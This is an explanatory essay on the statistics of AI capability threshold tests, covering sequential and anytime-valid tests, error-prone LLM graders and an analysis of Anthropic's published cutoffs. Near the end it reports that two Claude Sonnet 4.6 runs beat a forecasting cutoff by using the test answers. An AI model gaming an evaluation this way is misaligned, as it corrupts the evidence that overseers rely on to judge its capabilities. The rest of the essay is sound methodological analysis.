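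A developer who wants to allow five chances to pass could keep the total missed-crossing risk at 10% by reducing each test's risk to 2.1%. Pooling the attempts into a single test is usually better. Five tests use up to 430 attempts, and a single plan of that size can distinguish a rate of 10% from one of about 14% with both risks near 10%.

These figures assume independent tests. If the developer reruns the same tasks and the model does about as well on each as before, the verdict changes less often. Retesting with weaker prompts or fewer tools is worse, because it lowers the success rate itself. Some retests are legitimate, such as those after a server failure, but the evaluator should define what makes a test invalid before seeing its result.

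### Checking results during a test

A developer can get a similar effect within one test by watching the results and stopping at a convenient moment, which statisticians call peeking. With a conventional test at the 5% level, an evaluator who checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant one gets a false alarm about 14% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who checks after every observation and continues indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

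One solution is to plan the looks and use the same stricter cutoff at each, a method Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials. With five looks, the result must be at least 2.41 standard errors from the expected value, instead of 1.96, to keep the total risk at 5%.

An operating characteristic curve describes how often a procedure reaches each verdict, which depends on when people stop testing. Armitage describes a school of statisticians who think stopping rules don't matter, because they draw conclusions only from the likelihood of the data, which is the same whether or not the evaluator planned to stop at that point. That is a reasonable view of what the data show about one model, but it doesn't describe how often the procedure reaches each verdict.

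### Tests that remain valid under continuous checking

Wald's ratio can also protect an evaluator who has no stopping plan. For a model with a true success rate of 10%, the expected multiplier on each attempt is

$$0.1\times 2+0.9\times\tfrac{8}{9}=1$$

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. If the true rate is below 10%, the game is unfavourable and the chance is even smaller.

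The reciprocal of the ratio is a fair game for a model at 20%, since 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 9/8 = 1. An evaluator can therefore check the ratio after every attempt, declare "crossed" if it reaches 10 and "not crossed" if it falls to 1/10, and stop at any time. A model at or below 10% has at most a 10% chance of ever being declared "crossed", and a model at or above 20% has at most a 10% chance of ever being declared "not crossed". By Wald's formula, the test takes an average of about 51 attempts at 10% and 42 at 20%, slightly more than the 48 and 40 needed with boundaries of 9 and 1/9.

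Statisticians call tests with this kind of guarantee anytime-valid, and they call a running score like the ratio an e-process. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand price charts, uses an e-process because evaluators often stop runs early. It notes that the guarantee holds even if they stop because "the budget ran out".

If an evaluator stops while the likelihood ratio is between the boundaries, the test has no result, so a threshold policy needs a rule for that case. Treating the model as having crossed the threshold preserves the limit on missed crossings but not the limit on false alarms.

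The guarantee holds under retesting only if every attempt counts toward the same ratio. If a developer discards an unwelcome result and restarts the ratio at 1, each new attempt has up to a 10% chance of missing a crossing, and over five attempts the risk can again reach 41%.

### Sequential tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

Since the annotation study, researchers have applied sequential methods to language models themselves. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to find consistent lines of reasoning among a model's sampled answers. For a false alarm risk of 5% and a miss risk of 10%, its boundaries are 18 and 0.105.

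Some newer methods stop testing when the score estimate is precise enough, rather than when they can reach a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when a 97% credible interval, a Bayesian range for the model's score, is narrower than five percentage points or has almost stopped shrinking. Across nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software removed 57% to 97% of the trials, and the average score changed by only 0.6 points. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, which gives rare successes more time to appear. The lowest score in the main experiment was about 5%, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

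A narrow interval can still contain the threshold, so it doesn't limit how often an evaluator reaches the wrong verdict. Anyone using this software for a threshold decision would have to simulate the complete rule to find its crossing curve.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used Pocock's method on results from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. In another experiment, they discarded models as soon as they scored below 60 points and stopped testing the others when the score was known to within two points. This used 30% of the full sample, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule. They report that the rule discarded 86 models, but not how many would have scored above 60 on the full benchmark. Pocock's method requires observations to be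 independent and the number of looks at the data to be chosen in advance.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed the need to plan in advance when to check the results. They built confidence sequences, intervals that all contain the true score with a stated probability, however often the evaluator checks. An evaluator could declare a crossing once the whole interval is above the threshold. They also tried to shorten the test by using older models' results to choose the most informative questions, but choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better. The success of random choice is encouraging for tests of new capabilities, where there may be few earlier results.

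Zhou and colleagues went further and let the auditor choose both when to stop and which cases to examine. Their null hypothesis is that an AI system meets a required score in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew which subgroup was weak could show the failure with as few as 15 to 25 observations at a 5% risk of false alarm. They also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The required rate of agreement with human annotators was 83%, and the system reached 88% overall but only 58% in its worst category. By Wald's formula, an auditor who looked only at that category would need about 17 observations on average to show that the system fell short there.

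An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the simulations, auditors with weaker search strategies often passed systems that had a weak subgroup. A capability evaluator has the same difficulty when looking for a kind of task at which the model is unusually successful. The anytime-valid guarantee covers the tasks the evaluator chose, and the model may be more capable at others.

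## Certifying a language model with a grader that makes mistakes

Sequential methods reduce the number of attempts, but someone still has to decide whether each one succeeded. Grading open-ended answers takes an expert's time, so developers often use a second language model as the grader, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". These graders make mistakes, but all the curves so far assume perfect inspection.

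### What grading errors do to the curve

Two rates describe a grader. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. If a model's true success rate is p, the grader marks successes at the rate

$$p'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

Suppose the grader is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures. A model that succeeds 10% of the time then appears to succeed 18% of the time, and half of those apparent successes are failures graded as successes. A true rate of 20% appears as 26%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, points out that an uncorrected grader generally overstates low success rates and understates high ones. For this grader, the dividing line is a true rate of 50%.

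The plan (86, 12), which separates true rates of 10% and 20% when the grading is perfect, does badly with this grader. The binomial formula gives these chances of a "crossed" verdict:

| True success rate | (86, 12), perfect grader | (86, 12), 90% grader | (177, 38), 90% grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 43% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 80% | 10% |
| 15% | 53% | 96% | 53% |
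| 20% | 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

At a true rate of 10%, the grader's mistakes raise the false alarm rate from 8.6% to 79.6%. Raising the cutoff from 13 successes to 21 brings it back to about 8%, but the rule then misses a third of models with a true rate of 20%. To keep both risks within 10%, the evaluator has to separate apparent rates of 18% and 26%. The smallest plan that does this is (177, 38), which needs about twice as many attempts as the original plan and almost restores its curve.

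The cost rises quickly as the grader gets worse, because the gap between the two apparent rates is the original gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. By the approximate formula used for the defence tests, the numbers of attempts are:

| Grader is right | 10% and 20% appear as | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 10% and 20% | 80 |
| 95% | 14% and 23% | 120 |
| 90% | 18% and 26% | 174 |
| 80% | 26% and 32% | 374 |
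| 70% | 34% and 38% | 944 |

### Inspection error in industry

Quality engineers have used the same equation for decades, and call p′ the "apparent" fraction defective. A Virginia Polytechnic dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), says that the usual assumption of perfect inspection "ignores considerable evidence that most inspection operations are error prone". It calculates how errors in each direction change the probability of acceptance and the average outgoing quality.

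Misjudging good items usually does more damage than missing bad ones, because most items are good. Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983), in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*, give an example with lots of 100. The inspector examines 20 items, accepts the lot after finding at most one defective and rejects it after finding more than five. Otherwise the inspector examines another 40 and accepts the lot if the total found defective is at most five. Perfect inspection would always accept a lot with five defective items, because rejection requires at least six. If the inspector wrongly condemns one good item in ten, the chance of acceptance drops to 22%. For lots that are 10% defective, missing a quarter of the defects raises the chance of acceptance from 53% to 82%.

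According to *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025), errors flatten the OC curve, so a plan accepts more bad lots and rejects more good ones. The flattening is general, but errors don't always make a plan accept more bad lots. In the AI example, the false positives also move the whole curve, and missed crossings at 20% fall from 10% to 0.5%.

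Maisano and colleagues study plans in which several inspectors examine the same items independently. Majority voting gives sound operating characteristic curves even when error rates are fairly high, but requiring unanimity makes a plan far too strict unless errors are very rare. With majority voting, three independent graders that are each right 90% of the time would together be right 97.2% of the time, and the test would need about 101 attempts instead of 174. Three copies of the same language model probably share many mistakes, so the reduction would be smaller.

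### A test for unknown error rates

The plan (177, 38) works only if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, and in practice people have to label some answers to estimate them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates and certifies that a language model's failure rate is below a limit L. A "positive" in their test is therefore a failure by the model, which corresponds to a defect in a lot or a success in a capability test.

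1. People label a small random sample of the model's answers, and the grader labels the same answers. Comparing the two gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
2. The tester converts the limit to the grader's scale: L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L.
3. The grader alone labels a much larger sample, and the tester calculates the share it marks as failures.
4. The tester certifies the model if that share is below a cutoff somewhat lower than L′.

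For a 5% risk of certifying a model at the limit, the cutoff is

$$L'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n_J}+\frac{L^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of answers in the large sample, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers among the human labels. The first term under the square root accounts for chance variation in the large sample. The other two account for errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR, so the cutoff is stricter when there are few human labels.

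Like the traditional defence tester, Feng and colleagues use one level and put the guaranteed limit on the consumer's risk.

Their synthetic experiments use a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. For a model that really fails 15% of the time and should pass, the formulas give approximately:

| Grader is right | Limit on the grader's scale | Cutoff | Chance of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
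| 95% of the time | 27.5% | 23.7% | 99% |
| 90% | 30.0% | 24.8% | 82% |
| 80% | 35.0% | 28.1% | 42% |
| No grader, human labels only | 25% | 17 failures in 100 | 76% |

If the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, the model would almost certainly be certified in all three rows that use a grader. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". More grader labels can't close it, because with 10,000 of them, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

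### How 25 labels can mislead

Feng and colleagues describe the limit on wrong certifications as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. The cutoff is also less reliable with few human labels, because if the grader happens to make no mistakes on them, the formula treats it as perfect and adds no allowance for calibration. A grader that is right 90% of the time gets all 25 labels right in 7% of samples of that size. For very small sets of labels, Feng and colleagues suggest exact confidence bounds instead of the bell-curve approximation.

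Two worked cases from Feng and colleagues show how much the calibration sample can matter. Both use the same grader, a failure limit of 30%, and the same small model, which misclassifies 41% of tweets when asked to detect hate speech. In one set of 25 human labels, the grader wrongly marked 9 of 17 correct classifications as failures. The estimated FPR was therefore 53%, which raised the limit on the grader's scale to 67% and put the cutoff at about 46%. The grader marked 44.7% of the large sample as failures, so the model was certified when it should have failed. In the other set, the grader made no mistakes, the limit stayed at 30%, and the model was correctly denied certification. The human labels alone would have been misleading in that case because they included only three failures. Feng and colleagues picked these cases to show how the two methods can disagree, so such extreme samples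 are not typical.

One remedy is to rule out implausible error rates in advance, for example by assuming that the grader is better than chance. In their experiments this helped most with fewer than 50 human labels, but a wrong assumption can invalidate the test. A follow-up paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), derives the bounds from the labels themselves and estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when the error rates could also vary with the grader's confidence. The method deliberately accepts some bias to reduce variance, so an evaluator would have to check how it affects the risk of a missed crossing.

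### Results on toxic comments and unsafe answers

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on three public datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with new samples. For Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and Hate Speech Offensive, a collection of tweets, two small language models classified the texts and larger models graded the classifications. For SafeRLHF, the graders decided whether answers by the model Alpaca-7B were unsafe, and the dataset's safety labels served as the ground truth.

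The test kept wrong certifications near the intended 5% on all three datasets. It certified acceptable models more often than human labels alone did when the grader was good, and less often when the grader was poor. On the two classification datasets, it also did better relative to human labels alone when the classifier made more mistakes. In a separate synthetic experiment, the researchers held TPR at 95% and raised FPR from 5% to 75%. Wrong certifications stayed within the limit, but by an FPR of 50%, using the grader was only as good as using human labels alone, or worse.

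For Jigsaw, the grading system counted a classification as wrong only if two graders with different prompts both marked it wrong. The reported TPR was higher and the reported FPR lower than with single prompts. Two graders that must agree can't catch more failures than either catches alone, so the higher TPR must have some other cause, such as the choice of grader model.

They derived a condition for when the grader is worth using. With a true failure rate R and a very large graded sample, the test has more power than human labels alone if

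$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2>\frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\frac{L^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{R}+\frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-R}\right]$$

For the 15% model in the table above, a grader breaks even with human labels at about 91% accuracy. The condition is approximate, and the 90% grader in the table does slightly better than human labels.

The grader has to be better still in the capability test with levels of 10% and 20%. For a model at 10%, the condition requires the grader to be right about 93% of the time. If the grader is right 90% of the time, the false alarm rate is about 11% with 100 human labels, any number of graded attempts and a missed-crossing risk of 10%. Using the plan (100, 14) on the human labels alone would give a false alarm rate of 7% and miss 8% of crossings.

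### Prediction-powered inference

It may seem odd that adding thousands of graded answers can make a test worse. The reason is that Feng and colleagues' test uses the human labels only to study the grader and ignores how many failures those labels contain. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two datasets without discarding that count. It starts from the grader's average on the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the grader overstated the rate on the human-labelled answers. A refinement, PPI++, gives the grader a weight λ:

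$$\hat p=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar G_{\text{large}}-\bar G_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the success rate computed from the human labels, and the two $\bar G$ terms are the grader's averages on the large and small samples. Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, so if the grader is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

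Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than an estimate that corrects for TPR and FPR separately. Their formulas also show what 100 human labels are worth when a 90% grader has labelled an unlimited number of other answers:

| Method | Equivalent human labels, true rate 10% | Equivalent human labels, true rate 20% |
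|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Correction by TPR and FPR | 64 | 114 |
| PPI | 96 | 166 |
| PPI++ | 164 | 214 |

To turn PPI++ into a threshold test, the evaluator declares "not crossed" only if the estimate is far enough below p1. If the test is set to have a 10% chance of missing a crossing when the true rate is 20%, its false alarm rate when the true rate is 10% is under 1% by the normal approximation, compared with 7% for the human labels alone.

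PPI usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test in their own experiments too, although PPI didn't match a test with known error rates. They defend their approach as a diagnostic tool, since the evaluator learns how often the grader errs in each direction and whether a better one is worth finding. An evaluator can get this information without giving up power by calculating TPR and FPR from the same human labels and basing the verdict on PPI++.

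### When the grader treats the tested model differently

All these methods require the human-labelled answers to represent the answers under test, so error rates measured on an older model may not apply to a new one. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction by TPR and FPR remains valid for a different set of answers if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. A new model may not meet this condition, because its wrong answers may be more persuasive than the old model's, or its correct answers may take forms the grader doesn't recognize.

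Suppose the developer uses the plan (177, 38), designed for a 90% grader. If the grader's FPR on the new model's answers is 15% instead of 10%, a model with a true rate of 10% appears to succeed 22.5% of the time, and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 59%. If instead the TPR falls to 70%, a model at 20% appears at 22%, and the plan misses 47% of crossings instead of 10%. More attempts wouldn't help in either case, because the error isn't due to chance. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimate that is wrong by

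$$\frac{p\,\Delta\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\Delta\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

where the Δ terms are the changes in the grader's rates. The denominator makes the error larger when the grader is poor.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe example among biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting the marks using the same error rates for both models moved the estimate further from the truth, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

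Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model and reporting the difference. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same correction for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing it is safe. If TPR and FPR both rise by five points, TPR − FPR stays the same, yet a model with a true rate of 10% is measured at 23% instead of 18%. On mathematics questions, the measured differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

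PPI++ avoids the problem of shared error rates by using human labels of the tested model's own answers. In the biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. When people can rate only an unrepresentative sample of answers, the estimate needs further adjustment. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) proposes a way to combine such ratings with those of simulated raters.

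A developer without fresh labels could try to design the test for the worst plausible grader. Suppose the grader's TPR on the new model could be anywhere from 85% to 95% and its FPR anywhere from 5% to 15%. A model with a true rate of 20% might then appear as low as 21%, while a model with a true rate of 10% might appear as high as 23%. No number of graded attempts could keep both risks low over that whole range.

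## Anthropic's cutoff on hard software tasks

A computer can grade many software tasks by running the code, without a human expert or a second language model. In 2025 Anthropic used such tasks to help judge whether its Claude models had reached a capability level in its safety policy. It published the number of tasks, the number of runs and the cutoff, which is enough to draw a crossing curve. But there are two reasonable ways to draw the curve, and for a model slightly below the cutoff they give false alarm rates that differ by a factor of more than ten.

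### The published rule

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair problems from Python projects on GitHub. Human engineers have confirmed that all of them are solvable. A model receives a bug report and the relevant code, and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies a set of unit tests, small programs that check the code's behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test on the hard subset, the 42 valid problems estimated to take more than one hour to repair. A model crosses the cutoff if its average pass rate over 10 runs is "greater than 50%", which requires at least 211 successes in 420 attempts.

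The test helped Anthropic judge whether a model had reached a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of 2–8 hour software engineering tasks without help. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of the model, and to have worked out in more detail how more capable models could cause harm. Anthropic had separate tests for a higher threshold, which it later called AI R&D-4. A model would reach it by becoming able to take over the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

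The rule doesn't match the checkpoint exactly. Many tasks that take a little over an hour are easier than tasks that take two to eight hours, so a model could exceed the cutoff before it reached the checkpoint. Anthropic also wanted a model to "reliably complete a majority" of the tasks, but an average score doesn't measure reliability. A model that solved each task in six out of ten runs would score 60% and exceed the cutoff without solving any task reliably. Counting the tasks that a model solves in at least nine out of ten runs would be closer to the stated standard.

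### If only the runs vary

Suppose first that the 42 tasks are the only ones of interest. The model has a true success rate $p_i$ on task i, and chance affects the score only because the model may succeed in one run and fail in the next. A single attempt has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The score averages ten attempts at each task, so if the attempts are independent, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{42^2\times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{42}p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{420}$$

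where $\bar p$ is the average of the 42 rates. The two sides are equal when the model has the same success rate on every task. Otherwise the variance is smaller, because tasks that the model nearly always solves, or nearly always fails, add very little to it.

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is largest at a true average of 50%, where it is at most $\sqrt{0.25/420}$, or 2.4 percentage points. For a model with a true average of 45%, the cutoff is about two standard errors away, and the model has a 2% chance of crossing it under the bell-curve approximation.

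### If the tasks are a sample

The checkpoint concerns "a wide range" of tasks, and Anthropic could have tested a different set of 42. The model would have scored higher on some sets than on others, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce this error.

In the extreme case, a model solves each task either every time or never. All ten runs of a task then give the same result, so 420 attempts contain no more information than 42. The standard error rises to $\sqrt{0.25/42}$, or 7.7 points. A model that can solve 45% of all such tasks is then only 0.65 standard errors below the cutoff, and the bell-curve approximation gives it a 26% chance of crossing it.

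The exact figure is lower. A model of this kind solves a whole number of tasks and needs 22 of them, which the binomial formula gives a 21% chance. If 21 tasks were enough, the chance would be 31%. The approximation lands between the two because it ignores the gap between 21 and 22. Exact calculations, taking every task as equally hard in the first case, give these two crossing curves:

| True success rate | "Crossed", same 42 tasks | "Crossed", 42 sampled tasks, each always or never solved |
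|---|---|---|
| 35% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 40% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 45% | 1.8% | 21% |
| 50% | 48% | 44% |
| 55% | 98% | 69% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The curve for the same 42 tasks shows how likely Anthropic would be to get the same verdict if it repeated the test. Judging whether the model has reached the checkpoint requires the curve for sampled tasks, which shows how far the verdict can be trusted as a statement about the wider ability. The two curves roughly correspond to Type A curves, for a finite lot, and Type B curves, for the process that produced the lot.

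Anthropic published one level, 50%, and did not state any error risks. The operating characteristic curves show that, on the same tasks, the rule can distinguish 45% from 55% with about a 2% risk of a false alarm and about a 2% risk of a missed crossing. For the wider ability, it can distinguish 40% from 60%, with a 7% risk of a false alarm and a 12% risk of a missed crossing.

Extra runs improve only the repeatability of the test. With 100 runs instead of 10, the standard error on the same tasks falls below 0.8 points, but in the extreme case the standard error for the wider ability stays at 7.7 points. To separate 45% from 55% on the wider ability with both risks at 5%, Anthropic would need about 270 tasks.

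### The design effect

Most models are probably between the two extremes. Let μ be the model's average success rate over the wider range of tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same task. It equals the variance of the task success rates divided by μ(1 − μ). It is zero if all tasks are equally hard for the model and one if the model always or never solves each task. The variance of the score is then

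$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{420}\,\bigl[1+9\rho\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Kaur applied the same correction to families of similar prompts. Here, each family is the ten runs of one task. Dividing 420 by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would provide as much information. This is 420 when ρ is 0, about 76 when ρ is 0.5, and 42 when ρ is 1.

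Suppose a model solves 15 of the tasks every time, nine in half of its attempts, and 18 never. Its average is 46.4%. The standard error for repeated runs on the same tasks is only 1.1 points, because chance affects just nine of them. But the model's consistency within tasks makes ρ high, at 0.78, so the effective sample size is 52 and the standard error for its ability on similar tasks is 6.9 points.

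Anthropic could estimate ρ from the number of successes on each task. The cards give only averages, so an outside reader can't tell which curve is more accurate.

The standard error could be larger than 7.7 points, because bugs from the same project involve the same code, and a model that fixes one may be more likely to fix the others. Suppose the 42 tasks came from six projects with seven tasks each, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of tasks would be 42 / (1 + 6 × 0.2), or about 19, and the standard error would be 11 points. A model at 45% would then cross the cutoff roughly 30% of the time. Six projects would be too few to estimate that correlation well.

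All these formulas assume that the tasks, or the projects, are a random sample from the range of interest. The hard subset contains only Python repairs with bug reports and ready-made unit tests, so a model could be better or worse at other software work, and the standard errors don't include that difference. The benchmark is also public, and Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that training data may contain answers to public tests despite its efforts to remove them. This would inflate scores.

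### Why small tests need exact calculations

The difference between 26% and 21% is a mild example of a general problem with error bars on small benchmarks. Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which the distribution of an average approaches a bell curve as the sample grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) that such error bars are usually too narrow for small, specialized benchmarks.

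The usual standard error formula is least reliable for success rates near 0% and 100%. If a model solves none of 42 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true success rate were known to be zero. But 42 independent failures exclude only success rates above about 7%, according to the formula for zero-defect plans. Feng and colleagues' grading test has the same weakness when the grader makes no errors on a small human sample.

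The bell curve has roughly the right shape near 50%, as in Anthropic's rule. Most of the approximation's error comes from treating a whole-number count as continuous, and moving the cutoff to halfway between 21 and 22 brings the approximation to 21%. This adjustment doesn't correct for a wrong effective sample size, which is a much larger source of error here.

### What the models scored

No model with a published score on the hard subset crossed the cutoff.

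| Model | Date | Average tasks solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% |
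| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 increases the set to 45 tasks and the cutoff to 22.5, although the definition of the cutoff still mentions 42 problems. The average of 21.24 for Opus 4.6 can't come from ten runs, since the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. It fits 531 successes in 25 runs, the number of runs that Anthropic used for the full benchmark in the same card.

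If the 45 tasks include the original 42, Opus 4.6 solved between 18.24 and 21.24 of the original tasks on average, and Sonnet 4.6 solved between 18.7 and 21.7. Either model could therefore have crossed the old cutoff of 21, but only if it almost never solved the three added tasks.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 remained below the threshold, and its measured score did. But if its true average on those tasks is 48.2%, a repeat of the ten runs could cross the threshold up to 21% of the time.

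A rule meant to rule out a capability should have a low risk of missing it. To keep missed crossings at or below 10% for a model that can solve exactly half of the wider range, the cutoff would have to fall to about 40% in the extreme case. Opus 4 scored almost exactly that, and every later model scored higher. Even on the same tasks, the cutoff would have to be about 47%, which Sonnet 4.6 exceeded. The scores are therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the checkpoint, assuming the tasks are representative, but much weaker evidence that later models were.

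Failing to detect a crossing would have had limited consequences. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a separate threshold for help with weapons. By February 2026, Anthropic had met the checkpoint's requirements, so crossing it would no longer have triggered anything new.

### Other cutoffs in the same cards

The checkpoint originally had a second test, which used a published METR task where a model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A run succeeded if the program scored at least 80% on a measure of accuracy, and Anthropic set the cutoff at a 20% success rate. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both exceeded the cutoff.

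The cutoff was 20% for both models, but the number of trials differed, which changed the chance of reaching it. A model with a true success rate of 15% would reach the cutoff in 14% of tests with 46 trials and in 26% of tests with 29.

Anthropic called the test "saturated" and no longer valid for ruling out the capability, but it did not conclude that the models had reached the checkpoint. Its later cards list only the hard subset for the checkpoint. A low score could clear a model, but a high score led to further review and, in this case, to Anthropic dropping the test.

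For the higher threshold, Anthropic often reported a model's best run instead of its average. In the Opus 4.6 evaluations, it ran 30 trials of each test and usually reported the best one. If one success in 30 trials counts as reaching a cutoff, a model that succeeds in 2% of trials has a 45% chance of reaching it, and one that succeeds in 10% has a 96% chance. Reporting the best run suits a test of whether a model can ever do something, but it also lets one invalid run change the result. Two runs by Sonnet 4.6 beat the cutoff on a forecasting task, but Anthropic found from the transcripts that the model had used the test answers.

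Anthropic also tested several snapshots of each model during training and counted scores from any of them in its decision. This has the same effect as retesting a model and treating any crossing as final. If five equally capable snapshots each had an independent 1.8% chance of crossing the hard-subset cutoff, at least one would cross about 9% of the time.

### From cutoffs to overall judgement

By November 2025, several scores had reached the cutoffs meant to rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a score of 0.604 on a suite of research tasks, against a cutoff of 0.6. Scores above 0.6 called for "closer scrutiny", not an automatic verdict. Anthropic then decided that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, partly because none of the 18 employees surveyed believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role.

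The arrangement resembles double sampling, with the survey as a second sample after an inconclusive first one, but a double sampling plan fixes the cutoffs for both samples in advance. In November the survey had a cutoff, which Anthropic called provisional. It ruled out the model if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

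For Opus 4.6, the survey became the main basis for the decision and no longer had a cutoff. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Staff then contacted the five who had answered positively. Each had either been judging a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero of 16.

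Checking only the five positive answers can remove false alarms but can't find missed crossings, because some of the other 11 respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Five of 16 is under half, so the original answers would also have passed that part of the November rule. Anthropic described its position as a "gray zone" and said the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model.

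Anthropic also changed some cutoffs. In a trial with virology experts, it had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important sign of capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered this to fewer than 1.8 after consulting experts. The group using that model averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect the result, but a cutoff that can change between models has a different crossing curve for each value.

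Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made explicit the shift to relying on analysis and arguments for safety. Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. The policy's threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The threshold is still numerical, but the policy doesn't specify a test, sample size or cutoff for measuring it.

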